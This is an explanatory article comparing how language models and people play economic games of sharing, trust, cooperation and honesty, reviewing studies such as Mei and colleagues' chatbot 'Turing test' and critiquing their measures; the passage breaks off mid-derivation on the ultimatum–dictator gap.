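# How language models play economic games of cooperation, fairness, trust and honesty, compared with people

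## How do the games work, and how do people play them?

Economic games are short experiments in which people make choices that decide how much money they and the other players take home. The rules are simple, the players are usually strangers, and the best move for a player who cares only about money is easy to work out. Economists can therefore easily count departures from that move, and they use them to measure how much people share, trust, cooperate and tell the truth.

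Since 2023, researchers have had language models (AI systems that are trained on text and answer in text) play the same games and compared their choices with people's. A widely reported 2024 study found that chatbots acted more generously and cooperatively than most people. The question is whether this is true of models in general, and whether generous and cooperative play helps predict how a model behaves in real work.

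How models play these games matters in practice because companies now let them buy things and negotiate for customers. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives the example of Perplexity, an AI search company whose shopping assistant completes purchases, and argues that a model's habits in such dealings affect what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) gets. Social scientists are interested because models are much cheaper than human subjects, but models can stand in for people in experiments only if they choose roughly as people do. Researchers are exploring whether they could, as Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) note in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*.

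Researchers compare a model's choices with two benchmarks. The equilibrium prediction is what players would do if each cared only about their own payoff and expected the same of the others. The human baseline is what people do when they play. Economists use the term "social preferences" for people's willingness to give up money to benefit others, make shares more equal or return a kindness. They infer these preferences from choices, so a game supports the inference only to the extent that it rules out other motives.

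### The dictator and ultimatum games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. The equilibrium prediction is that the dictator gives nothing. Nobody can punish a stingy dictator or repay a generous one, so economists usually interpret a gift as altruism or a preference for equal shares.

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled about 25 years of these experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The average gift was 28.35 per cent of the money, according to *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability*, which used the figure as a benchmark for its own experiment. But in that experiment's sample of about 520 people, half of the dictators gave exactly half. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of the results, but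 they found that people give less when the dictator can also take money from the other player. Some of the generosity therefore seems to depend on which options the dictator has.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split of the $10, say $6 for herself and $4 for the responder. If the responder accepts, they get those amounts, and if he rejects the offer, both get nothing. Economists find the equilibrium by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive sum, because rejecting it would leave him with nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest sum possible, perhaps one cent.

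Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that people offered an average of 40.4 per cent of the total and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers. In the first ultimatum experiment, in 1982, one responder turned down 1.20 German marks out of 4. Polachek and colleagues note that responders often reject offers below 20 per cent of the total. The usual interpretation is that they would rather lose the money than accept unfair treatment.

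The proposer's motives are harder to infer. An offer of 40 per cent probably reflects both a sense of fairness and fear of rejection. The dictator game helps separate the two because the recipient cannot reject the split. People typically give less as dictators than they offer as proposers, which suggests that fear of rejection raises ultimatum offers.

A simple model of social preferences, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, shows how this can work. A player's satisfaction is

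own payoff − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far the player is ahead of the other),

where α measures dislike of being behind and β dislike of being ahead. Take a responder facing an offer of $2 out of $10. Accepting leaves her $6 behind and is worth 2 − 6α; rejecting is worth 0. She rejects if α is greater than one third. For a dictator who is ahead, each extra dollar given costs $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so giving is worthwhile only if β is greater than one half. Plenty of people could have an α high enough to reject low offers and a β too low to give anything away. Fairness as a responder and generosity as a dictator are separate traits, and a model could have one without the other.

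### The trust game

In the trust game, an investor has $10 and can send any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much to send back. If the investor sends $5, the receiver gets $15. If the receiver then returns $7, the investor finishes with $12 and the receiver with $8, plus any money the receiver started with. A selfish receiver would return nothing, and an investor who expected that would send nothing, which is the equilibrium prediction. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness, or reciprocity.

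*Cultures of Kindness* (Johnson and Mislin) covers 84 replications of the trust game across 29 countries. Investors sent 50.9 per cent of their money on average, and receivers returned 36.5 per cent of what they could have returned. The averages were almost the same, about 50 and 37 per cent, in the same researchers' later and larger collection, *Trust games* (2011), which covers 162 replications and more than 23,000 participants.

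Because the experimenter triples the money, an investor breaks even when the receiver returns one third. At 37 per cent, each dollar sent brings back about $1.11, so trusting an average stranger in this game earns a small profit.

Papers express returns in different ways, so it is easy to go wrong when comparing a model with people. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports that receivers in the original 1995 experiment returned about 90 per cent of the amount invested. That is about 30 per cent of the tripled sum, which is less generous than returning 37 per cent of it, and the average investor lost a little.

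The amount sent in the trust game reflects a mixture of motives, mainly trust. Someone might send money because they expect a return, or because they like the idea of a stranger getting three dollars for each one they give up. Johnson and Mislin describe a 2004 experiment by Cox that tried to separate these motives. His subjects played the trust game and two dictator games, in which no return was possible. In the dictator game where the gift was tripled, 63 per cent of senders still passed some money. Later work with the same design found that expected returns were the main motive for senders, while unconditional kindness mattered more for receivers.

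### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs researchers often use for language models, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player earns more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so the equilibrium prediction is that both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

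In one-shot games, which the players play only once, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time, according to the meta-analytic figure that Affonso uses as a baseline. I would treat that number as a rough centre, because cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, paid people to play eight versions of the game and found cooperation rates from 28 to 64 per cent. They described each version with three numbers. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Then

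- temptation = (T − R) / T
- risk = (P − S) / P
- efficiency = (R − P) / R

Efficiency had the most robust effect, with people cooperating more when mutual cooperation pays much better than mutual defection. Researchers disagree somewhat about the other factors. In *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-analysis of 96 studies, Mengel (2018) concluded that risk best explains the differences between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data using only games that meet the strict definition of a prisoner's dilemma, and found that the effect of risk was no longer significant.

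On these measures, the 5, 3, 1, 0 game has a temptation of 0.40, a risk of 1.00 and an efficiency of 0.67. The most similar of the eight versions has values of 0.38, 0.90 and 0.60. In that version, 38 per cent of British students cooperated, compared with 40 per cent of workers on Amazon's online job platform who played all eight games and 53 per cent of those who played only that one. A model that cooperates half the time in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game is therefore within the range of these human samples.

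Repeated games, in which the same partners meet for several rounds, give people a selfish reason to cooperate, because a partner may retaliate if they don't. But if everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish player defects in that round because no one can retaliate afterward. Then nothing done in the second-to-last round can affect the last one, so a selfish player defects there too, and so on back to the first round.

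In practice, people's cooperation unravels only partly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data of five experiments with 340 subjects. They found that people gradually learn to cooperate until some late round, as long as their partner does, and then defect. With experience, people start defecting earlier. Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round at 10 to 20 per cent, but Embrey and colleagues found that in most treatments it was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. Their subjects played the whole repeated game many times with new partners, which may explain the lower figure. By either estimate, few experienced people cooperate in an announced last round, so a model that does so differs from most of them.

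The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Four players have $10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally, so each player receives half of the total contributed. A player who contributes c, in a group that contributes C altogether, finishes with

10 − c + C/2.

Each dollar a player contributes returns 50 cents to that player and 50 cents to each of the other three. The contributor therefore loses 50 cents on every dollar, so the equilibrium prediction is to contribute nothing. But each player leaves with $20 if all four contribute everything, compared with $10 if nobody contributes. If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider gets $25 and the others get $15 each. People contribute 37.7 per cent of their money on average, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites.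 Economists treat contributions as a measure of cooperation, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With two players and two choices, the public goods game is a special case of that dilemma.

Researchers test honesty with sender-receiver games, in which an informed player sends a true or false message to an uninformed one. The receiver's choice then decides what both are paid, and the sender can often earn more by lying. Lies differ in how much each player gains or loses, and range from selfish lies to lies that help the receiver.

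### How much people differ

These averages are an imperfect guide to how people in general play, because results vary widely around them, partly with who the subjects were. Of the ultimatum game results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, 64 per cent came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Gächter and colleagues, students cooperated in an average of 2.96 of the eight games and online workers in 3.91. A baseline drawn from student samples may well understate how cooperative the general public is.

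Average ultimatum offers also vary between societies, from 26 per cent in a study of 21 participants in the Peruvian Amazon to 51 per cent in a study of 11 participants in Japan. *Social preferences across different populations* reviews research showing that offers in both the dictator and the ultimatum game tend to rise with a society's exposure to markets. But samples are often small and come from a single city, so they are weak evidence for claims about national character. One well-known study found higher ultimatum offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse.

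Results vary even more in the trust game. Across the 84 replications that Johnson and Mislin analysed, the average amount sent ranged from 9 to 89 per cent of the investor's money, and the average share returned ranged from 17 to 56 per cent. They estimate that differences in experimental procedure, such as the size of the stakes and whether the receiver also starts with money, explain about 40 per cent of the variation in trust and 30 per cent in trustworthiness.

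People in the same experiment also play differently from one another. *The determinants of trust* used large representative samples in six rich countries. Investors sent 6 units out of 10 on average, but 40 per cent sent exactly half, 28 per cent sent everything and 5 per cent sent nothing. In Japan 17 per cent of people sent one unit or less, compared with 6 per cent elsewhere. Among the British students in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a quarter defected in all eight games and 8 per cent cooperated in all eight.

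A model whose average is ten percentage points above a pooled human mean is still within the human range. To show convincingly that models are kinder than people, a study needs to compare them with human players who faced the same payoffs and, ideally, the same instructions.

### How a language model plays

A model plays by responding to a prompt, a text that describes the situation. In Affonso's version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prompt describes a ten-round game with another player, gives the payoffs for two options labelled J and F, lists both players' choices so far and ends with a request for the model's next choice. The neutral labels avoid the moral connotations of words like "cooperate", and shuffling them guards against a bias towards one letter. The list is needed because the model has no record of earlier rounds unless the researcher supplies one.

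Researchers collect multiple answers by repeating a game from scratch. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had models play the ultimatum game 50 times for each combination of model, sum of money and type of player, and wiped the context before each repetition. They asked for a reason and two amounts, one to keep and one to give, and discarded answers whose amounts did not add up to the total. Polachek and colleagues asked for only a number, 150 times per condition.

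A model's answers can differ between identical sessions because the software picks them partly at random. A model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one using those probabilities. A setting called temperature, which the experimenter can change, affects how much the answers vary. At low values the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often.

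Experiments on language models usually involve no real money. This let Polachek and colleagues add a stake of 200,000 rupees to a design whose largest stake with human players was 20,000. It also weakens the comparison with people. Oosterbeek and colleagues left studies with hypothetical money out of their meta-analysis because the results might not be comparable, and the same rule would exclude nearly every experiment on a language model.

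The most common statistical mistake concerns the number of players. A hundred people who each play once are a hundred players. A hundred sessions with one model are closer to one player answering the same question a hundred times with no memory of the previous answers. For a group of people, the total variance of choices has two parts:

variance between people's own averages + average variance within each person's choices.

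Repeated sessions with one model under one prompt can show only how a single player's choices vary, not how players differ from one another. Suppose 37 of 100 people cooperate, and a model cooperates in 37 of 100 sessions. Although the rates match, the people may be a mix of those who always cooperate and those who always defect, whereas the model is one player whose choice changes between sessions.

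Running more sessions with the same model and prompt gives a more precise estimate of how that model responds to that prompt, but no information about other models. Often the answers vary so little that extra sessions add little precision. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 repetitions and settled on 50 for this reason. A narrow spread in one model's answers also doesn't show that different models agree on what is fair.

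Human proposers in the ultimatum game most often offer half, but their mean offer is about 40 per cent because some offer less. A model that offers half in every session is therefore about ten points above the human mean. Because its offers never vary, any significance test will find a difference, even though the model makes the most common human offer. Comparing a model's usual choice with the range of individual people's choices is more informative than comparing averages. Conclusions about how much models vary also require data from many different models.

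## What did the first large comparison of chatbots and people find?

One study is the main source of the idea that chatbots play more kindly than people. In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had two versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT play a set of economic games and compared their choices with those of 88,595 people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in February 2024. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences announced it under the headline *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better*. One of the four researchers, the economist Matthew Jackson, works at the school.

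Both versions are long out of date, and newer models often play differently. The study still matters because it introduced a test of human likeness and a measure of generosity, and both are easy to misread.

### Who played, and for what

The researchers tested fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023 with the default settings, including a temperature of 1 and a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant. In the dictator game, they asked the model to divide $100 with another player, who had no say in the split, and to put the amount given in square brackets. Each model played each role in 30 separate sessions, with extra sessions for the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers dropped unusable answers, which made up about 1 per cent of GPT-4's replies and 13 per cent of GPT-3.5's in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games.

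The human choices came from MobLab, an online platform that instructors use to run economics games in class. They cover 2015 to 2023 and 59 countries, although 57 per cent of the sessions took place in the United States. Most players were college and high school students.

Few of them seem to have played for money. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade*, analysed ultimatum games from the same platform and note that most classes offered no cash. They found course syllabuses online for 58 of 490 sessions, with 1,772 observations. Only 108 of these involved real money. In the rest, students received course points for their results, credit for taking part, or nothing.

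The evidence is limited, but players with real money at stake offered more, an average of 47 per cent of the total compared with 34 to 39 per cent in the other groups. One might expect the opposite, since generosity costs unpaid players nothing. But the paid players apparently all came from experimental or behavioural economics classes at one type of college, so the classes may explain the difference as well as the money does. It is therefore unclear whether paying everyone would have made the models look more or less generous by comparison.

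### The results, game by game

The table below compares average choices. The human figure for ultimatum offers comes from Lin and colleagues, and the others come from Mei and colleagues' data.

| Game and measure | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: gift, out of $100 | 26 | 35 | 50 |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of $100 | 37 | 45 | 50 |
| Trust game: amount sent, out of $100 | 44 | 36 | 46 |
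| Trust game: amount returned, out of $150 | 59 | 113 | 89 |
| Public goods game: contribution, out of $20 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation in the first round | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |

GPT-4 offered exactly half the money in every session of both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 gave between $20 and $80, most often $30. Like people, it offered more when the other player could refuse, by about $10.

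The researchers asked responders in the ultimatum game for the lowest offer they would accept. GPT-4's most common answer was $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would accept. Its answers had a second peak at $50, close to the most common human answer. GPT-3.5's most common answer was $30.

GPT-4's choices are an odd combination under the Fehr–Schmidt model. Giving away half as a dictator requires a β (dislike of being ahead) above one half. Accepting $1 out of $100 leaves the responder $98 behind, so it requires an α (dislike of being behind) of about 0.01 or less. In those sessions, GPT-4 played as if it strongly disliked having more than the other player and hardly minded having less. But a responder who insists on $50 would turn down $49 to avoid being $2 behind, which requires an α above 24, so no single α fits both peaks in GPT-4's answers. The answers look more like two rules of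 thumb, "something is better than nothing" and "half is fair", than like one player's preferences. The many students who named about $50 probably followed a rule of thumb too.

In the trust game, the models differed from people mainly as receivers. When the investor sent $50, the receiver held $150. People returned $59 of this on average, and GPT-4 returned $89. GPT-4 usually returned either $100 (the original $50 plus half the profit) or $75 (half of the whole sum). GPT-3.5 returned about $113 on average and sometimes gave back everything.

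In the role of investor, GPT-3.5 was less trusting than the average student and GPT-4 only slightly more trusting, judging by the payoffs that Mei and colleagues report. An investor who sends x dollars brings the two players' combined payoff to 100 + 2x dollars, so the reported payoffs imply that people sent $44 on average, GPT-4 $46 and GPT-3.5 only $36. Mei and colleagues nevertheless write that both models sent more than people did. GPT-4 seems never to have sent more than half its money, whereas a sizeable group of people sent everything.

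The differences in the public goods game were small as well. Both models most often contributed half of their $20, which put their averages a dollar or two above the human one. (The averages in the table follow from the gains that the study lists, because doubling the pot makes a group's total gain equal to its total contribution.)

The largest gap was in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got $400 if both cooperated and $300 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $700 and the cooperator got nothing. By Gächter and colleagues' measure, the efficiency of cooperation in this game is only 0.25, compared with 0.67 in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. People tend to cooperate less when efficiency is low, so GPT-4's cooperation rate of 91.7 per cent is more striking. But the rates don't measure one-shot cooperation, because the game lasted five rounds and even a selfish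 player might cooperate in the first round to encourage the partner.

GPT-4's play in later rounds suggests that it was forgiving. When a partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 switched to defection in every session it had begun by cooperating. But in the third round it cooperated in 25 of 30 sessions, although the partner had by then defected twice. A strict tit-for-tat player, who always copies the partner's last move, would have kept defecting as long as the partner did. When the partner cooperated in the third and fourth rounds, GPT-4 cooperated in 25 of 30 sessions in the fifth and last round, where a selfish player has nothing to gain from cooperating.

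The study also included a gamble with no other player. One of 100 boxes contains a bomb, and the player chooses how many boxes to open. Each opened box earns a point, but the player loses everything if the bomb is in one of them. Opening k boxes earns k × (100 − k)/100 points on average, which is highest at 50 boxes. Both models chose 50 most often. People's choices varied more, and some opened only one box.

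Finally, the researchers gave the models a standard personality questionnaire and compared their scores with those of 19,719 people. GPT-4 scored as more agreeable than only 32 per cent of them, and GPT-3.5 than only 17 per cent. From these scores alone, one would have expected the models to be rather unfriendly players. Jackson's explanation, in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences announcement, is that pleasant manners and cooperative choices are different things, since an official can politely refuse a request.

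### How the "Turing test" works

In a standard Turing test, a person exchanges messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a test of this kind and found that people did no better than chance against three suitably prompted AI systems. The test that Mei and colleagues devised has no conversation and no human judge. It is a calculation with four steps:

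1. Draw one choice at random from the model's sessions and one from the human players'.
2. Look up how common each of the two choices is among people.
3. Count the more common choice as the more human one. If they are equally common, which usually means that they are the same choice, count a tie.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times for each role.

When two people's choices are compared, each side wins an average of 39.5 per cent of the time across the eight roles, and the rest are ties. GPT-4 won 45.2 per cent of its comparisons and lost 31.3 per cent, so it did better than a random person and passed. GPT-3.5 won 30.0 per cent, lost 45.3 per cent and failed.

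The prisoner's dilemma shows what the calculation rewards. In the first round 54.9 per cent of people defected and 45.1 per cent cooperated, so defection always counts as the more human choice. GPT-4 cooperated 91.7 per cent of the time and defected 8.3 per cent of the time. Therefore

- GPT-4 wins when it defects and the person cooperates: 0.083 × 0.451 = 3.8 per cent
- they tie when both do the same: 0.917 × 0.451 + 0.083 × 0.549 = 45.9 per cent
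- GPT-4 loses when it cooperates and the person defects: 0.917 × 0.549 = 50.3 per cent.

GPT-4 failed badly here, although it did what almost half of the students did. The test would rank a model that never cooperates far above one that matches the human distribution. A model that defected in every session would win 45.1 per cent of the time, tie 54.9 per cent of the time and never lose. A model that cooperated in exactly 45.1 per cent of sessions, as people did, would win and lose equally often, at 24.8 per cent each.

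In every game, a player who always makes the most common human choice wins or ties every comparison, because no other choice can be rated as more human. Passing the test therefore shows that a model tends to make common human choices, but not that its choices vary as people's do.

GPT-4 came close to this extreme. As a proposer in the ultimatum game, it always offered half, the most common human offer. It tied 33.9 per cent of comparisons, against people who also offered half, and won the other 66.1 per cent, against people who made offers that GPT-4 never made. It also always gave half in the dictator game, but there it lost 33.9 per cent of comparisons and tied 20.6 per cent. The losses mean that about a third of the students made a more common choice than giving half, almost certainly keeping everything. GPT-4 therefore looked more human in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game,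 even though it chose the same split in both.

Mei and colleagues recognise the problem in a footnote. An interrogator who knew the model's habits could compare how likely the model and a person were to make each choice, and would then always catch a model that made only the most common human choice. They preferred the simpler test because Turing's interrogator would not know the model's habits.

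News coverage blurred the distinction. A research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, another of Jackson's employers, described GPT-4 as statistically indistinguishable from humans, echoing the study's abstract. But anyone who saw 30 dictator games in a row, all with gifts of exactly $50, could tell they didn't come from 30 different students. We don't know whether one student playing 30 times would have varied more, because the data contain mostly one choice per person.

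### Turning choices into a weight on other people's payoffs

Mei and colleagues also tried to express each player's generosity as a single number. They assumed that a player values an outcome at

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff,

where b lies between 0 and 1. A player with b = 1 is purely selfish, one with b = 0 cares only about the partner, and one with b = 0.5 wants the largest total and doesn't mind who gets it.

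To estimate b, the researchers tried the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. For each value, they calculated the highest score a player could expect against human partners and what share of it the player's choices achieved. They squared the shortfall, averaged it over choices and games, and chose the b that gave the smallest average. The estimated b was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people.

A difference of 0.1 may sound trivial, but in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it falls right at a turning point:

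| Partner's choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3b + 3(1 − b) = 3 | 5b + 0(1 − b) = 5b | b is below 0.6 |
| Defects | 0b + 5(1 − b) = 5 − 5b | 1b + 1(1 − b) = 1 | b is below 0.8 |

A player with b below 0.6 faces no dilemma, because they value cooperating more than defecting whatever the partner does. For example, if b = 0.5 and the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to the player and defecting is worth 2.5. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 1.

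The table also shows a weakness of the formula. Under it, a player whose b is between 0.6 and 0.8 would defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, but real players tend to do the reverse. Most of the people in the study who had cooperated switched to defection after their partner defected, and so did GPT-4. The formula can't account for retaliation or returning a kindness because its weight on the partner's payoff doesn't change with the partner's behavior.

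Equal steps in b also do not mean equal differences in behaviour. With the study's payoffs of $700, $400, $300 and $0, both turning points fall at four sevenths, or about 0.571. Mei and colleagues made a second set of estimates, game by game, with a statistical model that allows for some randomness in choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, they estimated b at 0.572 for people and 0.568 for GPT-4. These estimates differ by only 0.004, yet people cooperated 45 per cent of the time and GPT-4 cooperated 92 per cent of the time.

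The overall estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 are also hard to tell apart, because they fit the choices almost equally well. To two decimal places, GPT-4's average error was 0.03 at both values, and people's was 0.05 at one and 0.04 at the other. GPT-4 and people differ more clearly at the altruistic end, where b is 0. The error there is 0.18 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for people, so GPT-4's choices served the partner much better.

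The formula has a further problem with the most famous result, the equal split in the dictator game. A dictator who gives away g out of $100 gets a value of

b × (100 − g) + (1 − b) × g = 100b + (1 − 2b) × g.

This formula is a straight line in g. If b is above 0.5, each dollar given lowers the value, so the dictator should keep everything; if b is below 0.5, she should give everything away. If b is exactly 0.5, the value is 50 whatever she gives, so every split is equally good. GPT-4 chose $50 every time, but no value of b makes that the single best choice.

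The researchers therefore tried a second form, which uses square roots:

(b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)².

Square roots make each extra dollar count for less the more a player already has, so moving money from the richer player to the poorer one raises the value. With b = 0.5, keeping everything is worth (0.5 × 10)² = 25, giving $20 is worth 45, and giving $50 is worth 50, so the equal split is now the single best choice. With b = 0.6, the best gift is about $31, close to GPT-3.5's most common choice. With this formula, the estimates for the dictator game differ clearly, at 0.50 for GPT-4, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.66 for people. However, the formula now builds in a preference for equality.

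In the ultimatum game, the best-fitting weight was 1, meaning purely selfish, for people and for both models. A purely selfish proposer who knew how these students responded would have offered about half, because they accepted half about 92 per cent of the time and often turned down less. GPT-4's equal offers earned it $46 on average, while human proposers earned $34. For a responder, accepting $1 is also the selfish choice. GPT-4 offered $50 in both games, but the method classed it as selfish in one and as equally concerned for both players in the other. A habit of splitting things equally would explain both offers.

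### Five companies' models

The findings above cover two models from one company. In December 2024, *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. All four of the original researchers worked on it, and it used the same games, the same human data and 50 valid answers for each game. The table gives the results for each company's leading model. The last column shows the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many of a model's choices would have to change, and by how much, to match the distribution of people's choices. A larger number means the model's choices are distributed less like people's.

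| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | "Turing test" wins | "Turing test" losses | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 94% | 40.6% | 37.2% | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 100% | 46.4% | 24.1% | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 60% | 29.9% | 52.9% | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 100% | 36.3% | 43.5% | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 100% | 41.6% | 36.0% | 20.5 |

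Every model cooperated more than the students, but the models' cooperation rates ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-4's results. Their results varied less in the dictator game, where most models usually gave half. All five models had their smallest error at b = 0.5, as did the two earlier models.

Xie and colleagues write that all five models did remarkably well on the Turing test. But Gemini and Claude lost more often than they won, which counts as failing by the original study's standard. The last column shows that the test measures something other than similarity to people as a group. Llama had the best record of the five and Gemini the worst, but they were equally far from the human distribution. Of all 17 models and versions the team tried, an old version of GPT-3.5 was closest to people, probably because its answers varied more. Xie and colleagues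 accept that the test doesn't measure this similarity, and they added the distance measure for that reason.

Gemini's play is also hard to describe with one trait. It was the least cooperative of the five models in the prisoner's dilemma, and it usually split the money equally as a dictator. But in many ultimatum games it offered the other player $90 to $99. Xie and colleagues interpret these offers as unusually strong altruism. They might also reflect a mix-up between the amount to give and the amount to keep, because keeping $90 to $99 would be close to the equilibrium prediction. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without the model's reasons for its offers.

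### The researchers' hopes and reservations

When the models differed from people, they were mostly more altruistic and cooperative. Mei and colleagues thought this might suit the models to negotiation, dispute resolution, customer service and caregiving. In an interview for the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Mei called the findings "more optimistic than concerning" and said they should increase people's trust in AI for certain tasks.

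The case for using chatbots in negotiation is weaker than the case for using them in caregiving. GPT-4 earned less for itself than a typical human player in every game except the ultimatum game. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, it would have earned an average of $205 against the students, compared with $345 for a student, while its partner would have earned $531. If it negotiated this way for a customer, the customer would earn less because of its generosity.

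Mei also argued that the games showed how models decide, not just what they say. This is partly true, because choosing between payoffs is more specific than stating values. But the models' choices were still written answers to a question about an imaginary $100, and the models gave up nothing by making them.

The researchers cautioned that their human players were students, that they had tested a few versions of one chatbot at one point in time, and that the results illustrate a method and do not describe AI in general. They also found that requests such as "explain your choice" could change how much GPT-3.5 gave, and they described their work on such effects as far from systematic. Jackson told Stanford that it was unclear how stable the behaviour would be, or how the models would act in other situations.

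Mei and colleagues also warned that uniform chatbot behavior could reduce the variety of personalities and strategies behind important decisions. One person who always splits money equally affects a few acquaintances, whereas a chatbot with the same habit deals with huge numbers of people. The researchers named product design, policymaking and education as areas where a narrow range of preferences would be a handicap.

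## Do models share more money than people in dictator and ultimatum games?

Some models share much more than people, some share almost nothing, and several switch between the two when the amount of money changes. GPT-4 tends to split everything equally, but not all models do. In tests published in 2026, models' average ultimatum offers ranged from 2 to 68 per cent of the money, compared with 26 to 51 per cent across human societies. In the dictator game, many models still give about half, while people give 28 per cent on average.

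### Ten models and the villagers of Northeast India

Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both games with five sums, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and two levels of starting wealth, collecting 3,000 answers per model. Their human data came from an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues published in 2011. In it, 916 people in villages in Northeast India, half of them proposers, played for real money. The largest of the experiment's four sums, 20,000 rupees, was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages.

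This human baseline is unusually low. Andersen and colleagues wanted responders to face low offers, so their instructions encouraged proposers to make them by explaining the reasoning behind the equilibrium prediction, which is the smallest possible offer. The villagers offered 19 per cent on average, less than half the usual 40 per cent.

The models read the same text, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it can't show whether they were generous or just unwilling to act on a hint. GPT-5.1 offered 45 per cent, far more than the villagers did but only slightly more than people offer in most experiments.

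The table shows each model's average over all five sums. The last column compares its ultimatum offers with the villagers' at each of the four sums both faced.

| Player | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer | Offers compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers (four sums) | not tested | 19% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | always higher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | always higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | always higher |
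| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | always higher |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% | depends on the sum |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | depends on the sum |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | depends on the sum |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | depends on the sum |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | always lower |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% | always lower |

(Two of the names may be wrong. The paper's list of software versions gives GPT-5 where the results say GPT-5.1, and Opus 4.5 where they say Opus 4.1.)

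The villagers offered a smaller share as the sum grew, from 24 per cent of 20 rupees to 12 per cent of 20,000, although only 24 proposers played for the largest sum. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose percentage offers fell steadily, and it started at 6 per cent. Several other models' shares went up and down as the sum grew. As a dictator, GPT-5.1 gave 46 per cent of 20 rupees, 13 per cent of 2,000 and 47 per cent of 200,000, so a study with only one sum could have found it either generous or stingy. Kimi K1.5 offered 19 per cent of 2,000 rupees as a proposer and 5 per cent or less of every other sum. These choices are hard to explain by a taste for fairness.

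Small additions to the prompt also changed the models' offers. GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 offered about 15 percentage points less when told they already owned 493 rupees, whereas wealth made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. Every prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated that request just before the answer, Opus 4.1's offers rose by about 21 percentage points, from matching the villagers' offers to being twice as large.

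### What the gap between the two games shows

People offer about 12 percentage points more as proposers in the ultimatum game than they give as dictators, and economists attribute this gap largely to fear of rejection. The gap can be small, but a player with consistent preferences about how to split money should never offer less as a proposer than as a dictator.

To see why, write v(x) for how much a player values giving x and keeping the rest, counting the outcome where both get nothing as zero. Write p(x) for the chance that the responder accepts x. A dictator chooses the gift g that makes v(x) as large as possible. A proposer chooses the offer that maximises

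p(x) × v(x).

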